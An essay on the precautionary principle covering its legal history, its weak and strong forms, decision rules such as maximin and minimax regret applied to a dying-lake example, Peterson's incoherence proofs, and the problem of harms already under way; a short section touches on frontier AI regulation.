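# The Precautionary Principle, Continuing Harms and the Regulation of Frontier AI

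## What the precautionary principle says

The precautionary principle is the idea that people should guard against a serious threat even when the scientific evidence for it is uncertain. Lawmakers have written it into environmental, food and health law, and critics have called it vague, paralysing and hostile to science. Much of its appeal comes from past regulatory failures. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles*, regulators often disregarded signs of danger, as with asbestos and lung disease, because nobody had yet proved the causal link, and by the time someone did, it was often too late to prevent severe damage.

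The precautionary principle has no generally agreed wording. The OECD's *Understanding and Applying the Precautionary Principle in the Energy Transition* cites the philosopher Per Sandin's count of at least 19 definitions. The name therefore covers a family of principles, which share the idea that uncertainty about a serious threat does not justify delaying protection against it. They differ on how serious the threat must be, how much evidence is needed to act, what the action should be and who has to prove what.

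### From German air law to the European Commission

"Precautionary principle" translates the German *Vorsorgeprinzip*, in which *Vorsorge* means roughly "care taken in advance". West German lawmakers developed the idea in the 1970s in response to damaged forests and polluted seas, restricting suspect substances while the evidence about them was still inconclusive. The OECD traces the principle to a Clean Air Act of 1970 and also points to a Swedish statute of 1969, which let authorities order protective measures or a ban without showing that harm would occur, so long as the risk was not too remote. *Federal Immissions Control Act Event*, an entry by the German Environment Agency (Umweltbundesamt), dates the main federal pollution statute to March 1974 and lists preventing harmful environmental effects among the statute's aims. The agency's *Precautionary principle* (2021) reports that the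 federal government made precaution a guiding principle of its environmental policy in a 1976 report and again in guidelines of 1986.

The idea entered international documents with the UN General Assembly's non-binding *World Charter for Nature* (1982), which passed by 111 votes to 1, with 18 abstentions. The European Commission, in its *Communication from the Commission on the precautionary principle* (2000), later called the Charter the first international recognition of the principle. The Charter's version was also one of the strictest. Paragraph 11 ruled out activities likely to cause irreversible damage to nature. Anyone proposing an activity that carried a significant risk first had to show that its expected benefits outweighed the potential damage, and the activity was not to go ahead if its adverse effects were "not fully understood". Read literally, that last condition would stop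 almost any new technology, because hardly anyone fully understands the effects of something new.

Ten years later, at the Earth Summit in Rio de Janeiro, governments settled on milder wording. In Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992), they agreed that where there are threats of serious or irreversible damage, they would not treat "lack of full scientific certainty" as grounds for putting off cost-effective measures against environmental degradation. Negotiators put similar wording into the climate and biodiversity conventions of the same year. The declaration refers to a precautionary "approach". The legal scholar Recuerda wrote in 2008 that the United States has opposed the word "principle" in such negotiations because a principle of law can bind courts. European governments, by contrast, made the precautionary principle a basis of common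 environmental policy in the Maastricht Treaty, also of 1992, though they left it undefined.

Wingspread is a conference centre in Wisconsin where 32 scholars, scientists, treaty negotiators and activists met in January 1998. *Wingspread Conference on the Precautionary Principle* (1998), by the Science and Environmental Health Network, which convened the meeting, records their complaint that under risk assessment and cost-benefit analysis, new products got the benefit of the doubt and victims had to prove the harm afterwards. The statement they issued has no legal standing, but philosophers and lawyers quote it about as often as the Rio Declaration.

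### Rio and Wingspread side by side

| | Rio, Principle 15 (1992) | Wingspread statement (1998) |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Threats of serious or irreversible damage | An activity that raises threats of harm to human health or the environment |
| Duty | Do not cite lack of full certainty as a reason to postpone measures | Take precautionary measures |
| Cost | Measures should be cost-effective; states act according to their capabilities | No mention |
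| Burden of proof | No rule | Falls on the proponent of the activity |
| Inaction | An argument against postponing action | "No action" is among the alternatives to examine |

Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration rules out only one excuse for delay, scientific uncertainty. If campaigners ask a government to ban a pesticide that may be killing bees, the government cannot refuse on the grounds that the science is unsettled. It can still argue that a ban is a needlessly expensive way to protect bees, or that the damage would be neither serious nor irreversible. Turner and Hartzell (2004), in *The Lack of Clarity in the Precautionary Principle*, argue that people who take no precautions at all conform perfectly to the Rio wording, provided they do not justify themselves by appeal to scientific uncertainty. They read the key clause correctly, but it follows a sentence telling states to apply the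 precautionary approach widely. And, as Turner and Hartzell themselves suppose, doubt about the science was the argument for delay that the drafters had in mind over greenhouse gases.

The Wingspread participants created a duty to act on any threat of harm, which is a low threshold. Turner and Hartzell ask whether someone with a little weed killer in a kitchen garden already poses such a threat. They also point out that the participants wrote that measures "should be taken" without saying who should take them or who should pay.

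The Rio Declaration refers to cost through the word "cost-effective", which usually means achieving a given result as cheaply as possible. Cost-benefit analysis is a different test, of whether the result is worth its cost. The Wingspread statement has no cost clause, but it requires examining the full range of alternatives, which is hard to do without considering cost.

How the principle treats inaction matters most for harms that are already happening. The Rio Declaration opposes delay. The Wingspread Statement asks decision-makers to examine every alternative, "including no action". In American environmental assessments, that phrase usually means not carrying out the proposed project, but it could also mean leaving present conditions alone. On either reading, doing nothing is an option whose effects somebody has to examine. That fits awkwardly with a burden of proof that falls only on people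 who propose an activity.

The European Commission tried to turn the principle into a procedure in its Communication of 2000. EUR-Lex's *The precautionary principle*, the EU's official summary, lists three preconditions: officials must have identified potentially adverse effects, evaluated the available science, and established how much uncertainty remains. Whether to act is then a political judgement about acceptable risk, and the Commission accepted that a decision to do nothing "may be a response in its own right". Authorities that do act must compare the benefits and costs of acting with those of not acting, and must keep their measures proportionate without aiming for zero risk. They may still impose a total ban where nothing less will do. Measures stay in force, with no fixed expiry date, while the evidence is incomplete and the risk too high, and officials must review them as the science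 develops. Academic critics cited by the OECD object that the Commission never defined the principle, set no minimum of evidence for using it, and neglected risk trade-offs, where a measure against one risk creates or prolongs another.

### Threat, knowledge condition, remedy

Sandin in 1999 and the philosopher Neil Manson in 2002 looked for what the competing formulations have in common. The shared structure has three parts: the threat, which is the harm feared (Manson calls it the "damage condition"); the knowledge condition, which is the evidence needed to trigger action; and the remedy, which is the action required. Any version can then be written as "if an activity threatens a certain kind of harm, and the evidence linking the two reaches a certain level, decision-makers should apply a certain remedy."

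Changing the threat, the remedy or the knowledge condition changes the principle. In 1987 the ministers of the North Sea states agreed that they might need to control the most dangerous substances before "absolutely clear scientific evidence" had established a causal link. Three years later they promised action against persistent, toxic substances even where no scientific evidence proved a link between emissions and effects. The threat and the remedy stayed much the same, but the knowledge condition became much weaker, at least on paper. The European Commission reprints both declarations and describes the later one as fleshing out the earlier, which understates the change.

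The hardest choice in drafting a precautionary principle is how demanding to make the knowledge condition. Manson argued that if the mere possibility of catastrophe is enough, then precautions count as threats too, because they might also end in catastrophe. Turner and Hartzell raise the opposite problem, that a demanding condition keeps the principle from applying in the uncertain cases for which people wanted it. A usable condition has to lie somewhere between these extremes, and none of the official texts specifies where.

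According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the economist Alan Randall proposed in 2011 that the remedy, the evidence and the threat should be considered together. He argued that a remedy should both protect people and produce evidence about the threat. The more evidence a remedy is likely to produce, the weaker the existing evidence and the smaller the threat needed to justify it. On this view, field monitoring of a new crop would need far less justification than a permanent ban. A regulator can also choose among remedies that stop an activity, make the harm less likely, reduce its size or arrange in advance to repair it. The European Commission counts funding research and issuing a public warning as possible precautionary measures too.

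The legal scholar Richard Stewart reduced the field in 2002 to four versions, which run from the least demanding to the most.

- *Non-preclusion.* Scientific uncertainty should not automatically rule out regulating an activity that may do significant harm. The key clause of Principle 15 belongs here.
- *Margin of safety.* Regulators should hold an activity below even a level at which nobody has observed or predicted an adverse effect. Toxicologists work in this spirit when they take a dose found acceptable in animals and divide it, usually by 100, to set a limit for humans.
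- *Best available technology.* Anyone carrying on an activity with an uncertain potential for significant harm must use the best technology available to reduce the risk, unless they show that there is no appreciable risk. Paragraph 11 of the World Charter for Nature contains a similar requirement.
- *Prohibition.* No such activity may go ahead unless its proponent shows that it presents no appreciable risk. The Charter's bar on activities with poorly understood effects comes close to this.

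Under the weak form of the principle, called non-preclusion, uncertainty alone is no reason to postpone protective measures. Under the strong form, a risky activity must be restricted until its proponent shows that it is safe enough. Prohibition is the clearest example, and the best-available-technology version has the same structure with a lighter restriction. The Wingspread version is harder to classify because it places the burden of proof on the proponent, as the strong form does, but its remedy is so open-ended that a regulator could arguably comply by paying for a study. The distinction matters because an argument for the weak form does not justify a ban, and someone can consistently object to bans while accepting the weak form.

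### Who has to prove what

The burden of proof determines who loses when the evidence is inconclusive. For most products on the European market, according to EUR-Lex, consumers and their associations must demonstrate the danger. For medicines, pesticides and food additives, the burden falls on the company instead, and the law treats the substance as hazardous until the company has done the scientific work. The European Commission allowed the same reversal in other fields case by case but refused to make it a general rule. German law divides the burden into two stages. According to the Umweltbundesamt, the state needs only plausible or serious indications of a risk, and whoever causes the risk must then rebut them.

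Opponents sometimes object that reversing the burden of proof would end all progress, because nobody can prove a thing safe. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats this as a misconception, since an activity's proponents only have to meet a set threshold of evidence. The misconception is somewhat understandable, because the Science and Environmental Health Network wrote in its own gloss on the Wingspread statement that those responsible for an activity "must vouch for its harmlessness", which sounds like a demand for certainty. How demanding a reversed burden is depends on where the threshold lies, and the slogan about reversing the burden doesn't specify that.

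A practical argument for placing at least part of the burden on proponents is that a company has a reason to test its product if it must show safety before selling it. If it may sell the product until someone proves it dangerous, it has a reason to avoid finding out. The legal scholar Alessandra Arcuri, who made this point in 2007, favoured sharing the burden, with those who want regulation bringing some evidence of serious or irreversible harm and those who want approval supplying information about the activity.

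### Risk, uncertainty and ignorance

Decision theorists give exact meanings to three words that the official texts use loosely. Under *risk*, decision-makers know the possible outcomes and can assign a probability to each, as an insurer can for house fires. Under *uncertainty*, they know the possible outcomes but have no probabilities for them, or only partial and imprecise ones. Under *ignorance*, they do not know all the possible outcomes. For example, when manufacturers first put chlorofluorocarbons into refrigerators, nobody had identified damage to the ozone layer as a possible outcome.

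Standard cost-benefit analysis needs a precise probability for each outcome, which it multiplies by the outcome's value before adding up the results. If a chemical has a 1% chance of doing £500 million of damage, the expected damage is £5 million, and a restriction that removes the danger for £3 million is worth having. If scientists can place the chance only somewhere between 0.1% and 5%, the expected damage is between £0.5 million and £25 million, and the same restriction may or may not be worth its cost. The philosopher Daniel Steel holds that scientific uncertainty is usually of this second kind, where people have a rough sense of the likelihoods but no precise figures. Some writers on precaution instead use rules that need no probabilities, such as maximin, which picks the option whose worst outcome is least bad.

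Precaution also differs from prevention. The Umweltbundesamt describes three situations. After damage has occurred, only repair is left. Where damage is foreseeable with reasonable probability, the state has a duty to prevent it. Precaution starts earlier, while knowledge of the damage, its extent and its causes is still incomplete. The economists Christian Gollier and Nicolas Treich, whom the OECD cites, describe prevention as managing a risk and precaution as managing the wait for better information. No sharp line separates the two, because science always leaves some doubt, but the distinction matters for continuing harm, meaning harm that goes on at some rate for as long as present conditions last. If the cause of such harm is well understood, prevention is enough to justify acting against it. Precaution applies when the cause is in doubt, or when the proposed remedy carries uncertain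 dangers of its own.

### False alarms and missed harms

A regulator who decides on incomplete evidence can mistakenly restrict something harmless (a false positive, or type I error) or permit something harmful (a false negative, or type II error). With the same evidence, the regulator can usually reduce one kind of error only by accepting more of the other.

In a hypothetical example, an agency screens 1,000 chemicals, of which 100 are harmful. Under a strict standard of proof, it catches 60 of the harmful chemicals and wrongly restricts 45 of the 900 harmless ones. Under a looser standard, it catches 90 and wrongly restricts 180. The looser standard therefore catches 30 more harmful chemicals but wrongly restricts 135 more harmless ones, or 4.5 for each additional harmful one caught. It is the better policy if missing a harmful chemical does, on average, more than 4.5 times as much damage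 as restricting a harmless one. That ratio varies enormously with the subject, because wrongly banning a food dye does little harm, while wrongly banning a vaccine during an epidemic causes deaths.

Scientists have good reason to keep false positives rare, because a false claim, once accepted, distorts later work. John Harris and Søren Holm raised a similar objection to precaution in 2002, arguing that anyone who systematically discounts the evidence on one side will end up with distorted beliefs and may do more harm than good. The philosopher Stephen John argued in 2010 that regulators, unlike scientists, have the job of reducing harm and should therefore tolerate more false alarms. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Martin Peterson proposed in 2007 that only decision-makers should have this preference for false alarms, leaving scientific standards unchanged. The European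 Commission likewise warned against confusing the precautionary principle with the caution that scientists apply to their data.

In practice, it is hard to separate caution in assessing a risk from caution in deciding how to respond to it. Risk assessors build in safety factors and worst-case assumptions before officials see the results. The European Commission acknowledges that combining such assumptions exaggerates the real risk, though it gives some assurance against underestimating it. An official who then adds a further margin counts the same caution twice.

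### Frontier AI

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A general-purpose model can write software, answer medical questions and draft contracts, so its developers cannot list all its uses in advance. People now invoke the precautionary principle over such models because all three of its parts are in dispute. Some researchers fear harms as severe as the loss of human control over AI, neither side accepts the other's estimates of their probability, and the proposed remedies range from safety tests to a halt in development. Opponents of a halt reply that delay also harms people, including patients who would have lived if AI had brought a treatment sooner.

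## Precaution as a rule for choosing

A precautionary principle can have a clear threat, knowledge condition and remedy and still give a decision-maker no way to choose, because every option, including doing nothing, may end badly. Philosophers have therefore tried to make the principle precise enough to determine which option to choose. Turner and Hartzell warned that more precise formulations are more exposed to decisive objections. Several of those objections are most serious when the harm has already begun.

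### Maximin, minimax regret and expected value

Decision theory offers several rules for choosing once someone has listed the options and their possible outcomes. *Maximin* selects the option whose worst outcome is least bad, and requires only a ranking of the outcomes from best to worst. *Minimax regret* selects the option whose largest possible regret is smallest, where regret is the shortfall from the best choice in the same circumstances. It requires numerical values, because a ranking doesn't give the size of the shortfall. The *expected value* rule, which underlies cost-benefit analysis, selects the option with the highest probability-weighted sum of values, and so requires both numerical values and probabilities.

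Suppose one option yields 7 or 6, depending on circumstances, and another yields 15 or 5. Someone using maximin chooses the first because 6 is better than 5, giving up a possible gain of 8 to avoid a possible loss of 1. If the circumstances that yield 7 or 15 are 99% likely, the expected values are 6.99 and 14.9, and choosing by the worst outcome looks absurd. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, which gives this example, concludes that maximin is not a plausible rule for decisions in general. People who defend it as a form of precaution limit its use to certain conditions.

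### The dying lake

In *The Limits of Precaution*, Hansson (1997) proposed maximin as a formal version of the precautionary principle. One of his examples is a lake that seems to be dying for reasons nobody fully understands. The authorities can add a large amount of iron acetate or do nothing. Some scientists think the lake will survive only if they add it. Others think the lake will recover either way, and a third group thinks it will die either way. Everyone agrees that iron acetate will do some harm to land animals that drink the water, though less than the death of the lake would do. The death of the lake has a value of −12 and the harm to the animals −5.

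| | Iron acetate saves the lake | Lake recovers anyway | Lake dies anyway | Worst outcome | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add iron acetate | −5 (0) | −5 (5) | −17 (5) | −17 | 5 |
| Do nothing | −12 (7) | 0 (0) | −12 (0) | −12 | 7 |

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy prints the first −5 as 5, but the regret of 7 it lists for doing nothing is correct only if the value is −5.

Under maximin the authorities do nothing, because −12 is better than −17. Under minimax regret they add iron acetate, because a largest regret of 5 is smaller than one of 7.

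Let *p* be the probability that iron acetate would save the lake and *r* the probability that the lake dies anyway. Adding iron acetate loses 5 for certain and another 12 if the lake dies anyway, so its expected value is −5 − 12*r*. Doing nothing loses 12 if iron acetate would have saved the lake and 12 if the lake dies anyway, so its expected value is −12*p* − 12*r*. The 12*r* terms cancel, so adding iron acetate has the higher expected value when *p* is above 5/12, or about 42%.

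The case in which the lake dies anyway does not affect the expected-value comparison, but it determines the choice under maximin. Suppose iron acetate did almost no damage, with a value of −0.1 instead of −5. Adding it would then have the higher expected value if its chance of success were above 1 in 120. Yet the worst outcome of adding it would be −12.1, slightly worse than the −12 from doing nothing, so maximin would still lead the authorities to do nothing. Maximin would likewise reject any remedy that has a downside and might fail to stop the worst of an existing harm, because the remedy's worst case is the full harm plus that downside. Maximin is therefore biased against trying uncertain remedies for continuing harms.

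Minimax regret avoids this. In the lake case, it favours iron acetate whenever the damage to the animals is less than half the loss of the lake, which is equivalent to assuming a 50% chance of success. The economists Anthony Chisholm and Harry Clarke supported minimax regret in 1993 because it gives some weight to forgone benefits and can recommend a measure that may not work if the damage from not taking it is large enough. Hansson disagreed. He argued that taking precautions means avoiding bad outcomes, above all the worst ones, so the precautionary choice is to keep iron acetate out of the lake. He also concluded in the same paper that precaution must apply equally to the remedy and the threat. That seems right, but it does not follow that the remedy's worst case alone should decide the matter.

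A different defect of minimax regret is that adding an option nobody ends up choosing can change the decision. Suppose engineers offer to dredge the lake. Dredging does damage worth −4 and saves the lake only where it would otherwise die with or without iron acetate. The largest regrets are now 13 for iron acetate, 11 for dredging and 8 for doing nothing, so under this rule the authorities should switch from iron acetate to doing nothing, although they have learned nothing new about either. If the offer to dredge is withdrawn, doing nothing is no longer acceptable. This breaks a condition that Stewart (2024), in *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability*, calls perhaps the most central one in the theory of choice, that an acceptable option should stay acceptable when other options are removed.

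### When maximin is reasonable

The philosopher Stephen Gardiner, drawing on John Rawls, argued in 2006 that maximin is reasonable when four conditions hold together.

- *Decision-makers cannot know the likelihoods, or can estimate them only very insecurely.* The lake probably qualifies, since the scientists disagree and nobody has attached probabilities to their opinions. It would take little to change this, however. Anyone who can say with confidence that iron acetate is more likely than not to work already knows enough to prefer it on expected value.
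- *They care relatively little about gains above the minimum that maximin guarantees.* The lake almost certainly fails this condition, because the guaranteed minimum is a dead lake.
- *The options that maximin rejects have unacceptable outcomes.* Adding iron acetate could leave a dead lake and sick animals, which many people would find unacceptable. But doing nothing could leave a dead lake too, and Gardiner's argument needs the guaranteed minimum to be acceptable.
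- *The outcomes are realistic.* The lake passes, because scientists hold each of the three opinions. Hopster lists other names for this requirement, including Henry Shue's "anti-paranoia requirement". Hansson thought it hard to find a principled way of drawing the line.

Gardiner's conditions therefore do not support doing nothing about the lake. Where harm is already under way, the most doubtful condition is that people care little about gains above the guaranteed minimum. That minimum then usually includes the harm, so relief from it counts as a gain, and anyone who cared little about that gain would care little whether the harm stops. The economist Jonathan Aldred explained the condition in 2013 by saying that some outcomes are so bad that no gain can outweigh them. This justifies maximin when the cautious option protects people from all such outcomes, but not when they may already be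 living with one.

The conditions fit other cases better. Gardiner's everyday example is buying insurance, where the buyer pays a modest premium, remains comfortable and avoids ruin. He also thought the conditions matched common intuitions about climate change, where the real dispute is whether they hold. *There is no core to precaution* (2009), however, argues that a handful of practices from navigation match people's precautionary intuitions better than Gardiner's single principle does.

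The philosopher Catriona McKinnon used maximin on climate in a similar way. She compared "Unnecessary Expenditure", in which people pay for precautions they turn out not to have needed, with "Methane Nightmare", in which they take none and the climate becomes catastrophic. Wasted money is the better of these worst cases. But that comparison assumes that the precautions work. If the catastrophe might happen despite them, the worst case of acting is the catastrophe plus the cost of the precautions, and maximin gives the same perverse answer as in the lake example. A better argument for climate precautions is that they lower the chance of catastrophe, but that argument relies on likelihoods, which maximin ignores.

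Some critics think that decision-makers cannot do without likelihoods. Greg Bognar argued in 2011 that decision-makers without probabilities can treat all the possibilities as equally likely and then maximise expected utility (expected value with outcomes measured by how good they are). He claimed that this gives the same answers as Gardiner's principle wherever that principle applies, and also gives answers where it doesn't. On the lake, each opinion would get a probability of one third, which is below 5/12, so the authorities would do nothing. But suppose the scientists who believe in iron acetate split into two camps over how it would work. There are now four opinions, the chance of success rises to one half, and the authorities should add it. The disagreement about chemistry has reversed the decision without making iron acetate any more likely to work. Defenders of precaution call this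 kind of false exactness the "tuxedo fallacy", Hansson's name for treating a messy choice as if it were a bet in a casino.

A decision rule can give worst cases extra weight without ignoring other outcomes. Buchak, in *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023), argues that this kind of risk-avoidance is a better foundation for precaution than a dislike of unknown probabilities. It makes sense even when the probabilities are known exactly. Bermejo-Luque and Rodríguez-Alcázar, in *Justifying the Precautionary Principle as a political principle* (2023), accept that putting safety before gains is not the only rational way to face risk, since heroes do the opposite. In their view, precaution becomes an obligation when people impose a risk on others who have not consented to it. Consent is a natural test for a new hazard, but it is less helpful when harm is continuing, because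 the people already suffering may not have consented to that harm either.

### Principles that adjust to the case

Daniel Steel and Alan Randall gave up looking for one fixed rule and asked how the threat, the knowledge condition and the remedy should fit together in each case.

In 2014, Steel turned the weak form of the principle, that uncertainty is no reason for inaction, into a requirement on how people decide. This requirement counts against cost-benefit analysis wherever nobody can supply the probabilities that the analysis needs, and against any knowledge condition so demanding that regulators keep putting off a decision. Steel adds two tests of proportionality. *Consistency* requires that a version of the principle not recommend both for and against the same measure. *Efficiency* requires decision-makers to choose the least costly of the measures that can be consistently recommended.

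To apply this, a regulator first chooses a safety target and treats failure to meet it as the harm. The regulator then looks for the least demanding knowledge condition that does not make the principle contradict itself. If the target is the survival of the lake, the condition might be that at least some scientists, on credible grounds, expect an option to lead to the lake's death when another option would prevent it. Doing nothing meets that condition and adding iron acetate does not, so the principle recommends adding iron acetate. Somebody might speculate, without evidence, that iron acetate could kill a lake that would otherwise recover. If bare possibility were enough, the principle would count against both options. Because the condition requires credible grounds, only the threat from doing nothing counts. If half the dose would work equally well, efficiency requires using half.

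The consistency test is Steel's answer to the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who objects that a strong precautionary principle forbids every option. Some proposed rules do have this problem. For example, a rule Martin Peterson formulated in 2003 excludes any option with a non-zero chance of an outcome below a fixed floor. With the floor at −15, it excludes iron acetate, and raising the floor to −10 also excludes doing nothing, which leaves the authorities with no options.

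Steel's method depends heavily on the choice of target. If the target were "no harm to any animal", the principle would recommend iron acetate because it protects the fish and forbid it because it harms animals on land. The narrower target avoids this contradiction by giving the lake priority over the land animals. That may well be the right priority, but neither of Steel's tests establishes it. The efficiency test compares remedies with one another and does not assess whether saving the lake justifies the harm to the land animals.

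Randall's 2011 scheme has a similar form. Once the evidence passes some level E and the threat passes some level T, the remedy should be stronger than some level R. He defines a threat as a chance of harm, so the harm's likelihood and size both count. His remedies include adapting to changed conditions as a last resort. When there is credible scientific evidence of a plausible threat of disproportionate harm, Randall wanted precaution to go beyond ordinary risk management, his term for measuring risks and then weighing costs against benefits. Even then, he treated precaution as one moral consideration to weigh against others, including economic and legal ones.

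Randall favoured remedies that also produce evidence, which suggests an option missing from Hansson's example. The authorities could treat one bay of the lake first. Suppose this trial costs 1 and shows whether iron acetate would save the lake, and that the lake can still be saved afterwards. The authorities then treat the whole lake only if the trial succeeds. The outcomes are −6 if iron acetate works, −1 if the lake recovers anyway and −13 if it dies anyway. By expected value, the trial is better than doing nothing if the chance of success is above 1/7, and better than immediate treatment if that chance is below 4/5. The scientists do not have to agree on a figure within this wide range for the trial to be the best choice. Its largest regret is only 1. Under maximin, however, the trial is still worse than doing nothing, because the worst outcome is −13 with the trial and −12 without it.

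Randall did not give general values for E, T and R, and probably nobody could. Regulators can use his scheme to decide whether to strengthen or weaken the remedy when the evidence or the threat changes, but they have to judge by how much.

### Peterson's proof

Peterson (2006) argued in *The Precautionary Principle Is Incoherent* that no version of the principle can reasonably guide decisions that may have fatal outcomes. He proved two theorems, each showing that a minimal precautionary rule conflicts with conditions that any rational chooser should accept. The decision-maker in his proofs judges probability only in qualitative terms, such as "not very likely". A "fatal" outcome is one bad enough for the principle to apply, and the boundary between fatal and non-fatal outcomes may be vague.

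In the first theorem, the precautionary rule is to prefer whichever act is less likely to have a fatal outcome and to treat two acts as equally good if they are equally likely to have one. Stewart gives a short proof that this rule conflicts with Peterson's condition that a bad outcome should count for more the likelier it is. In an invented example, act A has a 20% chance of killing 1,000 people and a 10% chance of killing 10,000, while act B has a 10% chance of killing 1,000 and a 20% chance of killing 10,000. Otherwise both acts end well. Each has a 30% chance of a fatal outcome, so the rule treats them as equally good. But A is obviously better, and Peterson's condition requires ranking it higher. Someone who believes in precaution can avoid the conflict fairly easily by dropping the clause about equally good acts and comparing the death tolls.

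Peterson's second theorem is harder to escape. Its precautionary rule applies only when the fatal outcomes of two acts are equally bad, neither is negligibly unlikely, and one is sufficiently more likely than the other. The chooser must then prefer the safer act. The theorem combines this with three conditions:

- *Dominance.* If one act turns out at least as well as another whatever happens, nobody should prefer the other.
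- *Total order.* The chooser can rank any two acts, and the rankings do not run in a circle.
- *The Archimedean condition.* If a nonfatal outcome becomes more likely at the expense of a better one, some non-negligible fall in the chance of a fatal outcome exactly makes up for it.

Suppose one way of using a pesticide has a 70% chance of a better harvest, a 20% chance of an ordinary harvest and a 10% chance of killing 1,000 people. A more restricted use has chances of 50%, 45% and 5% for the same outcomes. By the Archimedean condition, some reduction in the risk of death exactly makes up for the poorer harvest prospects. Suppose the reduction from 10% to 5% does so, which makes the two policies equally good. If a 10% risk is sufficiently greater than a 5% risk, the precautionary rule requires the chooser to prefer the restricted use, which is a contradiction because that policy cannot be both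 better than the other and equally good. Changing the percentages would not remove the contradiction, because the Archimedean condition guarantees that some such pair of policies exists.

Randall replied that Peterson had tested the principle in the wrong conditions. The proof assumes a complete list of outcomes, a complete ranking of them and at least relative likelihoods. Those conditions are ideal for ordinary risk management, so a principle meant for less favourable ones could be expected to do badly in them. Boyer-Kassem (2017), in *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent?*, similarly objected that writers on precaution often want the principle most when nobody can list the outcomes, as when the link between mad cow disease and a human brain disease came as a surprise. He also objected that the Archimedean condition assumes people can trade fatal outcomes against ordinary benefits,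 when treating an outcome as fatal is meant to rule out such trades. Peterson (2017), in *Yes, The Precautionary Principle Is Incoherent*, replied that Boyer-Kassem had not questioned the theorem's logical validity.

Boyer-Kassem's remaining objection concerns the precautionary rule itself, which compares only the most likely fatal outcome of each act. One act might have a 30% chance of a single disaster, and another a 20% chance of each of three equally bad disasters, no two of which can happen together. If 30% is sufficiently more likely than 20%, Peterson's rule favours the second act, which is not precautionary because its total chance of disaster is 60%.

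Stewart's paper weakens several of these replies. He proves versions of both theorems without assuming that people can compare all outcomes or all likelihoods, and he limits the second precautionary rule to acts that each have a single catastrophic outcome. He replaces the Archimedean condition with a much milder one, which requires only that, for at least one pair of acts, the chooser may accept the one with the higher risk of catastrophe. The new theorem still needs a list of outcomes, but Stewart allows the list to be provisional and vague, and he doubts that the principle has any interesting use without one. Randall's reply therefore works for cases of real ignorance but is weak for cases like the lake, where the possible outcomes are known.

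The conditions are so weak that the conflict is almost obvious without a proof. A rule that always rejects the act with a sufficiently higher risk of catastrophe allows no exceptions. This is a serious problem for precaution as an absolute rule, because most people accept exceptions. For example, a blind patient may reasonably choose an operation that could kill her for the chance to see. Stefánsson (2018) also proves impossibility results in *On the Limits of the Precautionary Principle*, and takes them to show how hard it is to reconcile such a rule with any trade-off between catastrophic risks and ordinary goods. The proofs are a much weaker objection to Randall's version, which he meant people to weigh against other considerations. Peterson himself still accepted precaution as a guide to what decision-makers should believe.

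Stewart suggests that the conflict arises partly because people try to follow precaution and weigh trade-offs at the same time, and that they could do one and then the other. In his two-step rule, decision-makers first keep only the options that are best on at least one reasonable set of probabilities. They then choose the one whose lowest expected value is highest. Suppose the scientists agree on a 20% chance that the lake dies anyway and put the chance that iron acetate would save it between 30% and 60%. Both options survive the first step, because the break-even probability of 5/12 lies within that range. Adding iron acetate has an expected value of −7.4 across the range, while doing nothing ranges from −6 down to −9.6, so the authorities add iron acetate. If they could not rule out any probabilities, the rule would reduce to maximin and they would do nothing.

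Paul Bartha and his co-authors reverse the steps, first avoiding catastrophe and then maximising expected utility. If the death of the lake is a catastrophe and the harm to the animals is not, this order favours iron acetate if it has any chance of working. If both are catastrophes, the choice depends on how they compare. Boyer-Kassem and Duchene (2023) generalise this approach and conclude that the hard questions are whether people can identify catastrophes and whether they can rank them.

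## Why harm already under way is a hard case

In Hansson's example, the lake was already dying while the scientists argued about iron acetate. Many precautionary rules instead address proposals for new activities that might do damage later. When the damage is already happening, holding back a risky remedy for safety's sake also lets the damage continue.

### What makes a harm continuing

If soot from a group of power stations kills 500 people a year, it will kill about 5,000 in ten years unless someone acts. Delay in dealing with a continuing harm like this allows more harm, and people can often estimate how much. They are also usually more certain that the harm exists than of what causes it or what would cure it.

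A single future harm has a deadline for preventing it. The legal scholar Stone (2001), in *Is There a Precautionary Principle?*, imagines an asteroid that will hit the Earth in 2300 unless people immediately start costly work to deflect it. Nobody suffers before the asteroid arrives, so waiting does no damage until the last date on which the work could still succeed, and after that date it is disastrous. A continuing harm has no such deadline, and each month of waiting does roughly as much damage as the month before.

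A lost benefit is an improvement that people could have had but did not get. In medicine it is hard to tell apart from a continuing harm, because when regulators hold back an effective drug, patients lose its benefit while the disease continues to harm them. Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, counts the resulting deaths as lost "opportunity benefits". The number of deaths is the same under either description, but people react differently because they dislike a loss more than they like an equal gain. If they think of the disease as part of normal life, they see a cure as a gain and its side effects as a loss. It is clearer to call an untreated disease a continuing harm and to keep "lost benefit" for improvements to lives that nothing is damaging, such as cheaper food for people who already eat well.

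Some harms are delayed effects of past acts. Someone who breathed in asbestos fibres in 1980 may develop cancer decades later, and a ban today cannot prevent that. Deaths may even rise for years after a successful ban, which can make it look like a failure. We can tell a delayed effect from a continuing harm by asking how much of the harm would stop if conditions changed today, and often only part of it would.

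In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom drew a related distinction between state risk and step risk. A state risk accumulates for as long as a state lasts. For example, the longer humanity has no defence against asteroids, the more likely one is to strike. A step risk comes with a transition and ends with it. Its size does not necessarily depend on how long the transition takes, just as running across a minefield twice as fast does not halve the danger.

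Suppose people face a 1% chance of disaster each year and could end that risk by taking a step that has a 10% chance of causing the same disaster. If they wait, the accumulated risk is slightly above 10% after 11 years and about 39% after 50. The step is therefore safer if the danger would otherwise last longer than 11 years. If the step would only halve the annual risk, the danger would have to last more than about 21 years for the step to be safer.

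A continuing harm builds up like a state risk, except that people are actually suffering it. Using a risky remedy often means accepting a step risk to end the harm. Some remedies also carry a risk that builds up, as when a patient has to take a drug every day for life.

### Risky remedies and harmful activities

People who discuss precaution and continuing harm often treat two kinds of case as one. In the first, a new measure would end the harm but is itself risky, as with an untested drug or a cleanup agent. In the second, an existing activity is causing the harm and the measure is to stop that activity, as with asbestos.

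When an existing activity is doing the harm, the principle favours intervention, so precaution does not always protect the status quo. The weak form removes an excuse for delay, and the strong form requires restrictions. Tobacco is an example of the failure that supporters of precaution want to prevent. Sunstein writes that scientific doubt, some genuine and some created by tobacco companies, held back a serious public health movement.

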